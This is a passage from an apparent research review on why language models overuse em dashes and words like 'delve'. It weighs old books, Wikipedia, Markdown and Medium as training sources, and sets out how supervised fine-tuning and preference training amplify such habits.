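Talkie's advantage is greatest on the first two types, where the answers are longer and style matters more. Underwood and colleagues explain that models trained mainly on recent text can do worse than chance on such questions because they assign higher probability to modern phrasing than to authentic period phrasing.

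Luo and colleagues found a similar effect with HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 items in an old prose style, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 per cent. Talkie's changed little. The rewriting may have altered the difficulty of the items, but that wouldn't explain why TypewriterLM improved and Qwen3-4B got worse.

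These results concern text that the models read, and only Kocur measures how often a stylistic feature appears in text that a vintage model wrote. Polish printers before 1918 spelled many words in two ways, such as *komisya* and *komisja* ("commission"), and later printers kept only the *j* form. In held-out text from the corpus, the *j* form accounted for 33 per cent of cases. The largest Wieszcz-XIX model used it in 27 per cent of cases and a smaller one in 31 per cent, while two modern Polish base models used it in 96 and 99 per cent.

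The intervals are wide (12 to 43 per cent for the largest model), so the match with the corpus is approximate. But the gap between the old and modern models is far too large to be due to chance. The weighted average predicts this for a base model.

In the same experiment, Kocur put four passages with only the older spelling before the prompt. The largest vintage model's use of the *j* form dropped to 3 per cent, and the modern models' use dropped to 45 and 77 per cent. Telling them that the text came from a newspaper of 1905 had almost no effect. A model evidently needs the older usage in its corpus to adopt it fully, and describing the period may not be enough to bring it out.

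The rate in the corpus depended on which libraries had scanned what. The *j* form made up 52 per cent of cases in texts printed in the Russian Empire, 24 per cent in those from Austria-Hungary and 7 per cent in those from the German Empire. One library in Kraków supplied almost four fifths of the text, and most of the corpus came from Austria-Hungary. A different set of scans from the same years could have doubled the model's rate.

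### Nobody has counted the dashes

There appear to be no published figures for how often Talkie, TypewriterLM or TimeCapsule uses em dashes or individual English words such as "delve", so there is not yet any direct evidence from the models that could best test the old-books explanation.

A first test would be easy because the group's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offers both Talkie and its web-trained twin for download under the name talkie. Researchers could have each base model continue the same openings at a temperature of 1 and count every form of dash, including double hyphens. If the models reproduced the rates of about 3 dashes per 1,000 words in old books and 0.58 on the web, 10,000 words from each would contain about 30 and 6 dashes. Even a small experiment could detect that difference, although it would need many separate texts because dashes cluster within a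 text.

The page listed no public training data in May 2026, so outsiders couldn't compare Talkie's rate with that of its corpus. TypewriterLM would be better for this comparison because Luo and colleagues released its corpus with the model.

Underwood and colleagues examined the style of Talkie's own writing, but their test excluded dashes. They trained a classifier to distinguish real historical passages from language models' imitations, after removing punctuation that might reveal which were which. On a scale where authentic prose would score 100, the Talkie base model scored 33, its chat version 32, GPT-6 Astra 24, and GPT-4o 6.

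Talkie's low score is surprising because the base model had no post-training and had seen almost no text by other models, yet its writing was recognisably different from that of people. This suggests that some of what makes prose sound machine-written comes from how models learn or generate text, whatever the corpus. But the classifier's training examples included imitations by Talkie itself, so it may have learned that model's particular weaknesses. Underwood and colleagues advise against giving the score much weight, because fine-tuning can easily raise it. A version of GPT-4.1 that they fine-tuned on period text scored 88.

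A second classifier estimated when each answer seemed to have been written. The Talkie base model's answers seemed 30 years too recent on average, and the chat version's 13 years. Underwood and colleagues think this is because more books survive from the end of the period, so Talkie's corpus leans towards the early twentieth century. GPT-6 Astra, though trained on modern text, follows instructions about the date much better and was off by only 4 years. When its imitations go wrong, they tend to exaggerate, with characters saying "thee" and "thou" where real speakers wouldn't have. A modern model can thus overuse an old feature even if it was rare in the period's books, because the model is imitating an idea of the past.

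### How modern habits return in post-training

Talkie also has a habit that old text probably didn't cause. To turn the base model into a chat partner, Levine and colleagues avoided modern chat transcripts and took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopaedias. They then used preference training, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rating how well Talkie followed instructions. Talkie's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

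After this reinforcement learning, an earlier version of Talkie with 7 billion parameters was "speaking in listicles" (articles in the form of lists). Its corpus contained lists, and no doubt the cookbooks did too, so it could write them, but it most likely wrote so many because the modern judge preferred them. Levine and colleagues mention the habit only in passing and give no counts from before and after, so the size of the change is unknown. If they are right about the cause, though, a model can acquire a modern tic without learning it from the modern web.

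Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this in TypewriterLM by restricting the vocabulary of its example answers. They accepted an answer only if every word came from the pre-1913 passage it was based on, or from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". An answer could still change a word's ending or correct a scanning error. Claude Opus wrote the questions for one set of 1,000 short exchanges, and a version of TypewriterLM wrote the questions for a larger set of 287,860.

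This rule should keep a word like "delve" out of the answers unless the old passage used it. But it covers only words and numbers, so it wouldn't necessarily keep out a modern model's punctuation or sentence patterns. A language model also ranked or filtered the examples in both sets, which could favour answers with a modern structure even if every word in them was old.

### Why modern models find old books harder to predict

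If modern models had taken much of their style from old books, they should find such books fairly easy to predict. Lowry-Duda and colleagues measured this for almost a million volumes from Harvard Library, using Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small modern model. Their measure, bits per byte, is the model's total surprise at a text divided by the text's length:

bits per byte = −log₂ p(text) / number of bytes

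A byte is roughly one letter in English. At 1 bit per byte, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives each byte is one half. At 2.5 bits per byte, it is about 18 per cent.

The median volume from the seventeenth century scored about 2.5 bits per byte. The median fell to 1.4 for the mid-nineteenth century and 1.0 for the mid-twentieth. English books followed roughly the same curve at slightly lower values. Books from 1860, when dash use peaked, are therefore noticeably harder for the model to predict than books from a century later.

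Scanning errors could produce the same pattern. Older pages are often in worse condition, and garbled text is hard for any model to predict. Lowry-Duda and colleagues note that OCR quality is fairly consistent across their English volumes, which suggests that the English trend is more than noise, but they haven't separated the two effects. The mix of books also matters. English books from the 1660s look unusually predictable because 58 of the volumes contain the laws of colonial Massachusetts, which repeat the same formulas.

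Kocur's results suggest how large the confound could be. On scanned Polish text, the modern model Bielik scored 1.58 bits per byte and the largest vintage model 1.15. On literary works that people had transcribed in modern spelling, the scores were 1.11 and 1.09. Bielik's disadvantage almost disappeared without scanning errors and old spellings, although the wording was still old. Other factors may have helped Bielik, since the transcriptions come from a public online library that its training data could have included, and literature differs from newspapers. A second, weaker modern model remained well behind on the transcriptions, but its disadvantage was about half as large as on the scanned text.

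English spelling has changed much less since 1860, so it probably accounts for less of the trend in the Harvard books. Even without confounds, a score for a whole book would be only indirect evidence about dashes, because a model could assign low probability to a novel's vocabulary and high probability to its punctuation. The same method could test dashes more directly if researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each dash and compared books of the same genre from different decades.

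## Wikipedia, Markdown and other web sources

Modern models are trained on far more web text than old books, so the web is a more obvious place to look for the source of their habits. One theory attributes their summarising tone and stock claims that a subject is important to Wikipedia, and another attributes their heavy use of em dashes to Markdown.

### How much Wikipedia models read

Wikipedia made up 3.0 per cent of GPT-3's training text, according to *SlimPajama-DC* (2023), which compares the sources of several corpora. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that Meta gave Wikipedia 4.5 per cent and went through it about two and a half times, but used most other text only once. DeepMind repeated Wikipedia even more often for its Chinchilla model, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022).

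Wikipedia's share of large corpora has since shrunk because they have grown much faster than Wikipedia. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had 3.69 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks available and used 2.51 billion. To match LLaMA's 4.5 per cent in a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens, they would have had to include all 3.69 billion tokens 72 times. LLaMA's share was higher partly because its copy covered 20 languages, while Olmo 3's covered only English. *SwaFlow* (2026) uses Olmo 3's mix for a newer family of models. Wikipedia can still be prominent in small corpora. The corpus in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) has almost as much Wikipedia text as the Olmo team had available, but only 60 billion tokens in total.

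| Training mix | Tokens in training | Wikipedia's share | Passes over Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 1% | 3.4 |
| LLaMA (2023) | 1.4 trillion | 4.5% | 2.45 |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 5.93 trillion | 0.04% | 0.7 |
| Small research models (2026) | up to 50 billion | 6.0% | up to 0.8 |
| SwaFlow (2026) | 2 trillion | 0.04% | 0.3 |

Developers save Wikipedia for late in training, which an average share can obscure. NVIDIA trains its open Nemotron models first on a varied mix and then on a higher-quality one, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives Wikipedia as its example of what the second mix favours. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the switch came after about 15 trillion tokens for the largest model in the family, three quarters of the way through pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues also think that small, valuable sources do little in pretraining and are better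 kept for midtraining. Text used late in training probably has more influence per token, because less training follows that could override it.

### Why a small source can matter

The prompt can compensate for a tiny sampling weight. Suppose a base model receives an opening that is 500 times as likely to begin an encyclopaedia article as any other text. The probability that the text is an encyclopaedia article is then 17 per cent if such articles make up 0.04 per cent of the corpus, and 96 per cent if they make up 4.5 per cent. Wikipedia could therefore strongly influence how a model explains what a glacier is but have almost no influence on how it writes a cover letter.

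Developers have also used Wikipedia as a standard for judging other pages. *Dolma* (2024) describes how LLaMA's developers scored web text by its similarity to Wikipedia and used a second classifier to find pages like those that Wikipedia cites. NVIDIA has partly abandoned this approach. Its researchers report in *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) that older filters, including one trained on Wikipedia and books, removed 18 per cent of the text that a newer classifier rated highly. They stopped applying those filters to the pages it rated highly. But newer classifiers have a similar bias. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that they gave pages higher scores after a chatbot had rewritten them in Wikipedia's style.

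Rewriting web pages probably adds more encyclopaedic prose to training data than any other method. Su and colleagues had Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, rewrite pages using five prompts, one of which asked for the style of Wikipedia. The Wikipedia prompt produced 709 billion tokens, which is 11 per cent of their dataset and roughly 190 times as much text as the Olmo team had from Wikipedia itself. NVIDIA later used the same prompts on more pages and produced another 2.1 trillion tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) applies the method to Portuguese, using a small Qwen model to rewrite web pages in four styles, one of them modelled on Wikipedia.

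Some models have thus been trained on far more imitation Wikipedia text than real Wikipedia text. How closely the imitation resembles the original depends on the model that wrote it. Wikipedia's editors have plenty of experience with encyclopaedia articles written by chatbots.

### What Wikipedia's editors see

Wikipedia volunteers maintain a guide to signs of AI writing so they can help one another find undisclosed chatbot text. It contains examples from articles, drafts and discussions. Since March 2026, English Wikipedia has banned articles written or rewritten by language models, with a few exceptions.

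Models plausibly learned their explanatory tone from Wikipedia. An encyclopaedia article explains a subject to a stranger in an even, impersonal voice, which is close to what people ask assistants to do. Milička and colleagues found that most models write more informational prose than human authors, which is consistent with this. But textbooks, manuals and academic papers are informational too, and Olmo 3's corpus contains more than 300 times as much text from academic PDFs as from Wikipedia.

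Stock claims of importance could have a similar origin. Wikipedia only has articles on subjects its editors consider notable, so many of them explain why the subject matters. The guide's editors suggest that models have read a lot of praise for famous people and tend to replace unusual facts with it. In their example, the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". They call this regression to the mean, but a model that only reproduced the average would praise its subjects no more than the average page does. A model exaggerates only if it describes a minor subject the way people describe major ones.

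Models' training data certainly includes Wikipedia, both its articles and the pages behind them, such as its guidelines. Chatbots asked to write for the site often repeat phrases from those guidelines, such as "independent coverage". They also add articles to categories that Wikipedia has since renamed, such as "American hip hop musicians", which is now "American hip-hop musicians". These details have few possible sources, so they are good evidence of what was in the training data, but they don't show that Wikipedia determines how often a model uses the word "pivotal".

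The guide's other examples suggest that Wikipedia is an unlikely source of that habit. One edit described the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute as "marking a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". Another called an Ethiopian town "vibrant" and placed it "nestled within the breathtaking region of Gonder". According to the editors, chatbot text tends towards advertising or travel writing even when the prompt asks for an encyclopaedic style. A model that had simply learned these phrases from Wikipedia would use them in an encyclopaedia article about as often as Wikipedia does, so they wouldn't stand out to editors.

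Wikipedia's rules also forbid much of what models overuse. Its style manual warns against puffery, and gives the example of calling Bob Dylan "the defining figure of the 1960s counterculture". It recommends reporting facts instead, such as his inclusion in *Time* magazine's list of the century's most important people. Other rules prohibit analysis that no source supports and vague attributions such as "experts argue". Human editors often break these rules, but the rules should still make such phrases rarer on Wikipedia than on sites without similar rules.

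Models even avoid the typical opening of a Wikipedia article, which says what its subject "is". They often write that a gallery "serves as" an exhibition space or that a town "boasts" a market. A study that the editors cite found that GPT-3.5 used "is" and "are" less often than the human authors when it revised 10,000 abstracts.

The vocabulary typical of language models has also changed quickly. Wikipedia's editors associate "delve", "tapestry" and "testament" with GPT-4, and "emphasizing", "enhance" and "showcasing" with GPT-5. Wikipedia's older articles, which all these models could have been trained on, stayed much the same.

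This evidence is limited because the editors collect striking examples and don't calculate rates. They also mostly notice text that looks out of place. A habit that models learned from Wikipedia would look normal there, so the editors might never list it. The guide is therefore much better evidence about promotional phrases than about the neutral summarising voice, which may well owe something to Wikipedia.

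### The missing count

A direct test would be to take web pages from before ChatGPT and compare how often "rich cultural heritage" or "plays a vital role" appears in Wikipedia, travel pages, press releases and news. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

The closest evidence comes from *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025), which used GPT-4o mini to revise Featured Articles, the ones Wikipedia's editors consider the site's best, as they stood on 1 January 2022. The revisions changed the frequencies of some words enough that the paper used those words to estimate how much models had influenced later articles. Any instruction to revise invites some changes, but if the model had taken its word frequencies from Wikipedia, there would be little reason to expect its revisions to make particular words more or less common in Wikipedia's own prose.

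Travel and promotional pages are a more natural source for words such as "nestled". The web is full of such pages, and quality filters don't remove them all. After they had started training *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA's researchers noticed that their classifiers had given high scores to some uninformative translated pages, including advertisements.

Even so, such pages explain only how a model could have learned the phrases. A request for an encyclopaedia article should lead the model to produce encyclopaedic prose, in which travel-guide phrases are rare. Phrases from promotional pages could still appear with low probability, as in the earlier example of essays and chat, but no one has measured whether this happens often enough to explain the overuse. The alternative explanation is that post-training favours enthusiastic prose in every genre.

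### The Markdown hypothesis

John Gruber published Markdown in 2004, with help from Aaron Swartz, as a simple way to write for the web. A hash sign marks a heading, asterisks mark bold type and a hyphen can start a list item. Freeburg argues that the em dash is what remains of this notation when a model writes ordinary prose.

Freeburg traces models' em dashes to the huge amount of Markdown in their training data, from sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code. Markdown uses hyphens to mark list items and lines of hyphens to separate sections, so in this account models learn to associate dashes with structure. When a user asks for plain prose, the model leaves out headings and lists but still tends to mark boundaries. Freeburg acknowledges that the em dash isn't part of Markdown, but it looks like the other dashes and is acceptable inside a sentence, so the model uses it there. Post-training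 then makes the habit stronger or weaker.

To test this, Freeburg gave the twelve models the same essay topics again, this time telling them to write "flowing prose paragraphs" and avoid Markdown. The instruction removed all headings, lists and bold type from eleven models' essays and nearly all from the twelfth's, but its effect on dashes varied widely among the models.

| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words, no instruction | Markdown forbidden | Change |
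|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | −14% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | −22% |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | −35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 | −84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | −98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0 | −100% |

In a separate run, Freeburg also forbade em dashes by name, but GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words. In longer essays of about 5,000 words, it used 6.97 per 1,000 despite the ban. Forbidding only Markdown in the separate run lowered GPT-4.1's rate from 11.51 to 8.20 and Claude Opus 4.6's to 0.19. The size of the Markdown effect is uncertain, since this 29 per cent reduction for GPT-4.1 was twice as large as the one in the first run.

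### What the suppression tests show

GPT-4.1 still uses em dashes in its essays when told to avoid headings and lists, and Freeburg takes this as evidence that the dashes are a remnant of Markdown. But the dashes would also remain if they had nothing to do with Markdown, just as commas would. Freeburg states that semicolons don't resist suppression in the same way, but the study counted only em dashes and Markdown features. Counting commas, semicolons, colons and parentheses in the same essays would provide the missing comparison.

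The Claude results are better evidence of a connection, because dashes and Markdown almost disappeared together. These models may treat the dash as a kind of formatting, or the request for "flowing prose" may have discouraged dashes directly, since a dash interrupts a sentence. A prompt that asked for flowing prose without mentioning Markdown would separate these explanations.

If models used dashes as a substitute for Markdown structure, they should use more of them when a prompt forbids Markdown. Eight of the ten models that used any dashes used fewer under that instruction. The increases in the other two, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were so small that Freeburg attributes them to chance.

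One result in Freeburg's counts modestly favours the hypothesis. Without formatting instructions, models that used more Markdown also tended to use more dashes, with a correlation of about 0.57 across the twelve models. However, models from the same company are hardly independent, and there are large exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which used less than one Markdown feature per 1,000 words but had the second-highest rate of dashes. Both habits could also come from post-training that rewards polished, organised answers.

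### Four dashes from a base model

Freeburg compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model wrote four dashes, or 0.49 per 1,000 words, and the tuned version wrote none. The base model's essays contained 28 Markdown features and the tuned version's contained 5, so the model had learned a fair amount of Markdown before post-training. If learning Markdown leads a model to use dashes, the base model should have used many, but its rate was slightly below the 0.58 that Pew Research Center found on English web pages. These counts are unstable, because the tuned version used Markdown about three and a half times as often in Freeburg's main test.

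Freeburg interprets the four dashes as a sign of a tendency that Meta's post-training suppressed and other companies' amplified. Like the combination with old books, this interpretation fits both high and low rates, which Freeburg acknowledges makes it hard to test.

### How much Markdown is in a corpus?

Freeburg didn't count dashes or Markdown in any training corpus, and describes doing so as future work. The claim that Markdown dominates training text may not be true. Sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow convert Markdown to HTML, the language of web pages, before visitors see it. Ettinger and colleagues extracted plain text from the HTML, so much of the Markdown that people typed probably never reached Olmo 3 in that form. Raw files from code repositories keep their Markdown. Some developers also remove Markdown deliberately, as Su and colleagues did with the double asterisks in their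 rewritten pages.

Wikipedia is an unlikely source of Markdown because it has its own notation, wikitext, which the Olmo team removed from its copy of the site. Chatbots often put Markdown into Wikipedia articles, where it doesn't work, and the site's editors note that chatbot companies' instructions tell models to use it. Such instructions can't explain Freeburg's results, because GPT-4.1 used 6.27 Markdown features per 1,000 words in tests run without them.

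Researchers could count the dashes that mark structure in training data. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) looked up phrases in the Pile, a public corpus of 383 billion tokens, and in a 2.6-trillion-token version of Dolma, using an index that returns the number of exact matches. If the index preserves line breaks, a similar search could compare dashes at the start of a line with dashes inside sentences. Even if most dashes marked structure, that wouldn't show that they cause models' em dashes. The hyphen that starts a list item and the em dash are different tokens, and training a model to predict one doesn't directly make the other more likely.

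Freeburg suggests a better test: looking at models trained on text with very little Markdown. If the Markdown hypothesis is right, these models should use few dashes even before post-training. Freeburg thought no suitable corpora were available, but the corpus of the vintage model Talkie comes close. Counting dashes in the output of Talkie and its web-trained twin would test both the Markdown and old-books explanations, which make opposite predictions. If Talkie used far more dashes than its twin, it would show that a model can learn to use dashes often without Markdown, but not where modern assistants learned to do so.

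### Medium and automatic dashes

Tony Stubblebine, Medium's chief executive, says in *Medium CEO explains how AI is changing writing* (Johnson, 2025) that models use em dashes because "the AI is trained on Medium", whose articles are full of them. Johnson doubts this and asks whether Medium would also take credit for "delve" and "crucial".

Vibber recalls in *AI Uses Em-Dashes Because Bloggers Do* that the blogging software WordPress was already turning double hyphens into em dashes automatically in 2003, before Medium did. Vibber's older site has been in Common Crawl for years. Web text therefore contained automatic em dashes long before GPT-3.5, which hardly used the mark.

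As Goedecke argues, automatic conversion can't explain overuse, because it changes the punctuation character but not how often a writer interrupts a sentence. Stubblebine's claim could still be right if Medium's authors used more dashes than other people. There is no published count for Medium, but Brewster found only about one em dash per 1,000 words in popular Substack essays from before ChatGPT. If Medium's articles were similar, a model trained only on them would have used dashes at about a quarter of GPT-4o's rate.

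## What post-training does to the style learned from the corpus

Models could have learned habits from old books, Wikipedia and Markdown pages, but there is little evidence that any of these sources determines how often the habits appear. Post-training could determine this, because it can greatly change how often models use a phrase while the corpus stays the same.

### How preference training changes probabilities

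Let P₀(y | x) be the probability that the starting model, usually one that has been through SFT, gives answer y to prompt x. Let r(x, y) be the reward, a number that is higher for answers raters prefer. Training looks for new probabilities P₁ that maximise

average reward − β × D(P₁, P₀)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P₁ / P₀) over the new model's answers. It is 0 when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes differences from the starting model.

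*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the solution. Multiplying the expression by −1/β turns it into the divergence between the new model and a reweighted version of the old one, plus a term that training can't affect. A divergence can't fall below 0, and reaches 0 only when the two match. The best new model is therefore the reweighted version itself:

P₁(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

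Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every answer to a given prompt, which means that it cancels when we compare two answers, A and B:

P₁(A) / P₁(B) = [P₀(A) / P₀(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β)

Training multiplies the old odds between two answers by an amount that grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If β is small, raters' slight preferences produce large changes. Answers with equal rewards keep their old odds, and an answer that the starting model would never give still has a probability of 0. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as a form of Bayesian inference in which the base model is the prior.

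Raters can also strengthen the corpus's influence. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they tend to favour answers that are already likely under the base model, even among equally correct ones. Suppose this preference adds α × log P₀(y | x) to the reward. The old probability in the formula, P₀, is then raised to the power 1 + α/β, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature, but over whole answers instead of single tokens. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the equivalent temperature is 0.67. So even a mild preference for conventional wording could turn the most common choices in the corpus into tics.

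The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but developers usually stop earlier. Some also leave out the penalty. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage has none, so the formula doesn't apply there and nothing in the objective keeps the model near its starting point.

### Words that raters slightly prefer

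Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for words that post-training had made more common, then tested whether people like them. They gave the first half of each of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B. Each version wrote over two million words of continuations. The table shows some of the largest increases.

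| Word | Base model, uses per million words | Tuned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 49 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 33 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 17 |

The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those significantly more often than the human writers did in the real second halves, so these are mostly tics in the ordinary sense.

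The exact ratios are unreliable. The base model's rates are all multiples of about 0.6, which suggests that 0.6 represents a single use, and the ratio for "nuanced" could easily have been several times higher or lower. The ratio for "underscore" seems to be based on about seven uses. The list also includes words that are there by chance, such as "radar", which was a topic of several of the abstracts.

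A bigger problem is that Meta's tuned version had been through both SFT and preference training. Juzek and Ward attribute the increases mainly to preference training, arguing that no other difference between the versions, including instruction tuning, was known to cause overused words. Later research on SFT makes that assumption doubtful.

For the rating experiment, Juzek and Ward had the tuned model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts. They then chose 30 pairs of versions of about equal length, one with many words from the list and one with few. They recruited 400 people in the Global South, 90 per cent of them in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters there. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the version with more of the tuned model's words 52.4 per cent of the time.

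If every rating were independent, a result this far from an even split would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. But each person rated up to 20 pairs, and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward's regression, which allows for this, also gives 52.4 per cent, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50 per cent. They report it as highly significant, but their test compares the share with 0 instead of with 50 per cent. The experiment is therefore only suggestive evidence of a preference.

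Such a small preference could still matter, as an illustrative calculation shows. Reward models commonly assume that the log-odds of a rater choosing A over B equal the difference in their rewards. A share of 52.4 per cent therefore gives a reward difference of log(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.096. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the formula multiplies the odds by exp(0.096 / 0.1), or about 2.6. If the starting model used the richer wording in 10 per cent of its answers, the new model would use it in about 23 per cent.

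The result depends heavily on β. The odds would rise by only a fifth at β = 0.5, but almost sevenfold at β = 0.05. Uncertainty in the ratings matters just as much. Given the regression's standard error, the 95 per cent interval for the multiplier on the odds at β = 0.1 runs from about 0.8, a slight decrease, to 9.

The multiplier also applies to a group of words together, so if five words shared the preference equally, each would gain only 21 per cent. For "underscore" alone to rise 29-fold at β = 0.1, raters would have to prefer answers containing it about 58 per cent of the time. Either Llama's raters had stronger preferences than Juzek and Ward's participants, or something else added to the effect. It could be the reward model, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) concludes that standard pipelines magnify subtle quirks in the preference data, or it could be SFT.

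"Nuanced", the word that increased most, went against the pattern. When the richer version contained it, people chose that version only 46.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to participants. If people have learned to recognise it as a sign of AI, ratings collected now can't show what raters thought of it when Meta trained the model.

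### The argument over "delve"

The experiment did not test "delve" itself, because Juzek and Ward removed every version that contained it or another notorious AI word. They had learned to do so from their first study, in which they tried to find out why ChatGPT overused 21 words in scientific abstracts. "Delves" was the most striking, rising from 0.21 uses per million words in biomedical abstracts from 2020 to 14.38 in early 2024.

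"Why Does ChatGPT 'Delve' So Much?" considers seven possible causes of the model's overused words, including the pretraining data, the model's architecture and human feedback, and finds no evidence that the training data were responsible. GPT-3.5 used "delves" 183 times per million words when it wrote abstracts. The highest rate in four collections of human-written research abstracts, news and Wikipedia text was 3.2, so no mixture of these collections can by itself explain GPT-3.5's rate. OpenAI could have trained on other text in which "delves" is far more common, but nobody has identified any.

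The evidence is weaker for "boasts", "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing". GPT-3.5 used these words less often than they appeared in at least one of the four collections, so a suitable mix of ordinary sources might be enough to explain how often it used them.

When the newer GPT-4o mini wrote abstracts from the same summaries, it used "delves" 23 times per million words, down from 183 for the earlier model, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. A different training corpus would have to be oddly selective to cause both changes. Juzek and Ward list deliberate intervention by OpenAI, a reaction among raters, and quirks of their own method as possible explanations.

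One test of the architecture's role compared how well two versions of Llama 2 predicted the abstracts. The base model predicted ChatGPT's abstracts about as well as the human ones (scores of 1.63 and 1.62, where lower is better), but the chat version predicted ChatGPT's clearly better (0.89, against 1.05 for the human ones). Both versions have the same architecture, so the difference must come from post-training. However, the test covers the whole text, not just the 21 words. The result was also less clear for Llama 3.1, whose base model already predicted ChatGPT's abstracts slightly better than the human ones.

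In the first rating experiment, 201 people in India showed no significant preference overall. When one of the two abstracts had "delve" in its first sentence, they chose the other about 58 per cent of the time, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT.

In 2024 the investor Paul Graham posted that he had noticed the word "delve" in a stranger's pitch, implying that a chatbot had written it. According to *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025), many of those who objected were Nigerians, in whose English such words are not unusual. This suggested that ChatGPT had learned the word from African English, which became a popular alternative explanation.

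The hypothesis has two versions. In one, the corpus contains a lot of Nigerian writing, and the model uses the vocabulary of that writing everywhere. In the other, which McGill University associates with the journalist Alex Hern, the influence comes from African workers whom AI companies hired to rate answers. The corpus version fits poorly with the Llama comparison. Of 32 words, including "delve", that earlier research had described as typical of models, 28 were more common in the tuned Llama than in its base model. If the corpus had made these words so common, the base model should have used them just as much.

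Juzek and Ward checked the dialect claim in the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for most national varieties, and found no variety in which the 21 words were especially common. But this is a weak test for rare words. In Juzek and Ward's collection of mostly news text, all forms of "delve" occur about four times per million words. A variety that used them twice as often would be expected to have about eight uses in a million words instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance.

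Goedecke accepts the African English explanation for "delve" but not for the em dash, because his sample of Nigerian English contains so few dashes. Their rate is less than half the already low rate Pew found for English web pages. Nigerian writers evidently don't have a dash habit that raters could pass on, although raters could still like dashes in text they read while seldom typing them.

Juzek and Ward's second experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because it had no comparison group of British or American raters. Juzek and Ward offer two other reasons why raters might favour such words. Raters tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Raters also work quickly, often on unfamiliar subjects, and may treat impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality. If the second explanation is right, the effect would be the same whether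 the hurried raters were British or Nigerian.

### Favourite answers and supervised fine-tuning

Single-word answers make it easier to see which stage creates a habit. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name something in each of 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool, eight times per model. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the tree answers and "hammer" 95 per cent of the tool answers. The models said "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time when asked simply to pick a word.

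In 82 of the 96 categories, models gave at least one answer that is more common in general English than their favourite. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", but only 4 of 828 answers named it as a vegetable. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. If models chose answers in proportion to their frequency in general English, the favourites would have an average share of 12 per cent, but their actual share was 63 per cent.

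This rules out the simplest corpus explanation, but the corpus may still matter. A model that has just read "Name a tree" should draw on text in which people name trees, where "oak" may be much more common than its overall frequency suggests. People also have favourites, which their writing probably reflects, but something has exaggerated them in the models. In the 20 categories for which Parikh had comparable human data, the top answer made up 36 per cent of people's first responses and 69 per cent of the models' answers. For trees, 31 per cent of people said "oak".

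Parikh tested the training stages of several open models. The table shows how often each stage gave the favourite answer of the 105 models.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

SFT produced the largest rise for all three. Part of the rise comes from learning to answer the question, since a base model may continue the prompt in some other way. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities the models assigned to about six common answers per category. The base models already ranked the favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance. SFT didn't raise that share, although in the largest model it moved more probability to the favourite. For most categories, then, SFT strengthened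 a ranking that pretraining had produced.

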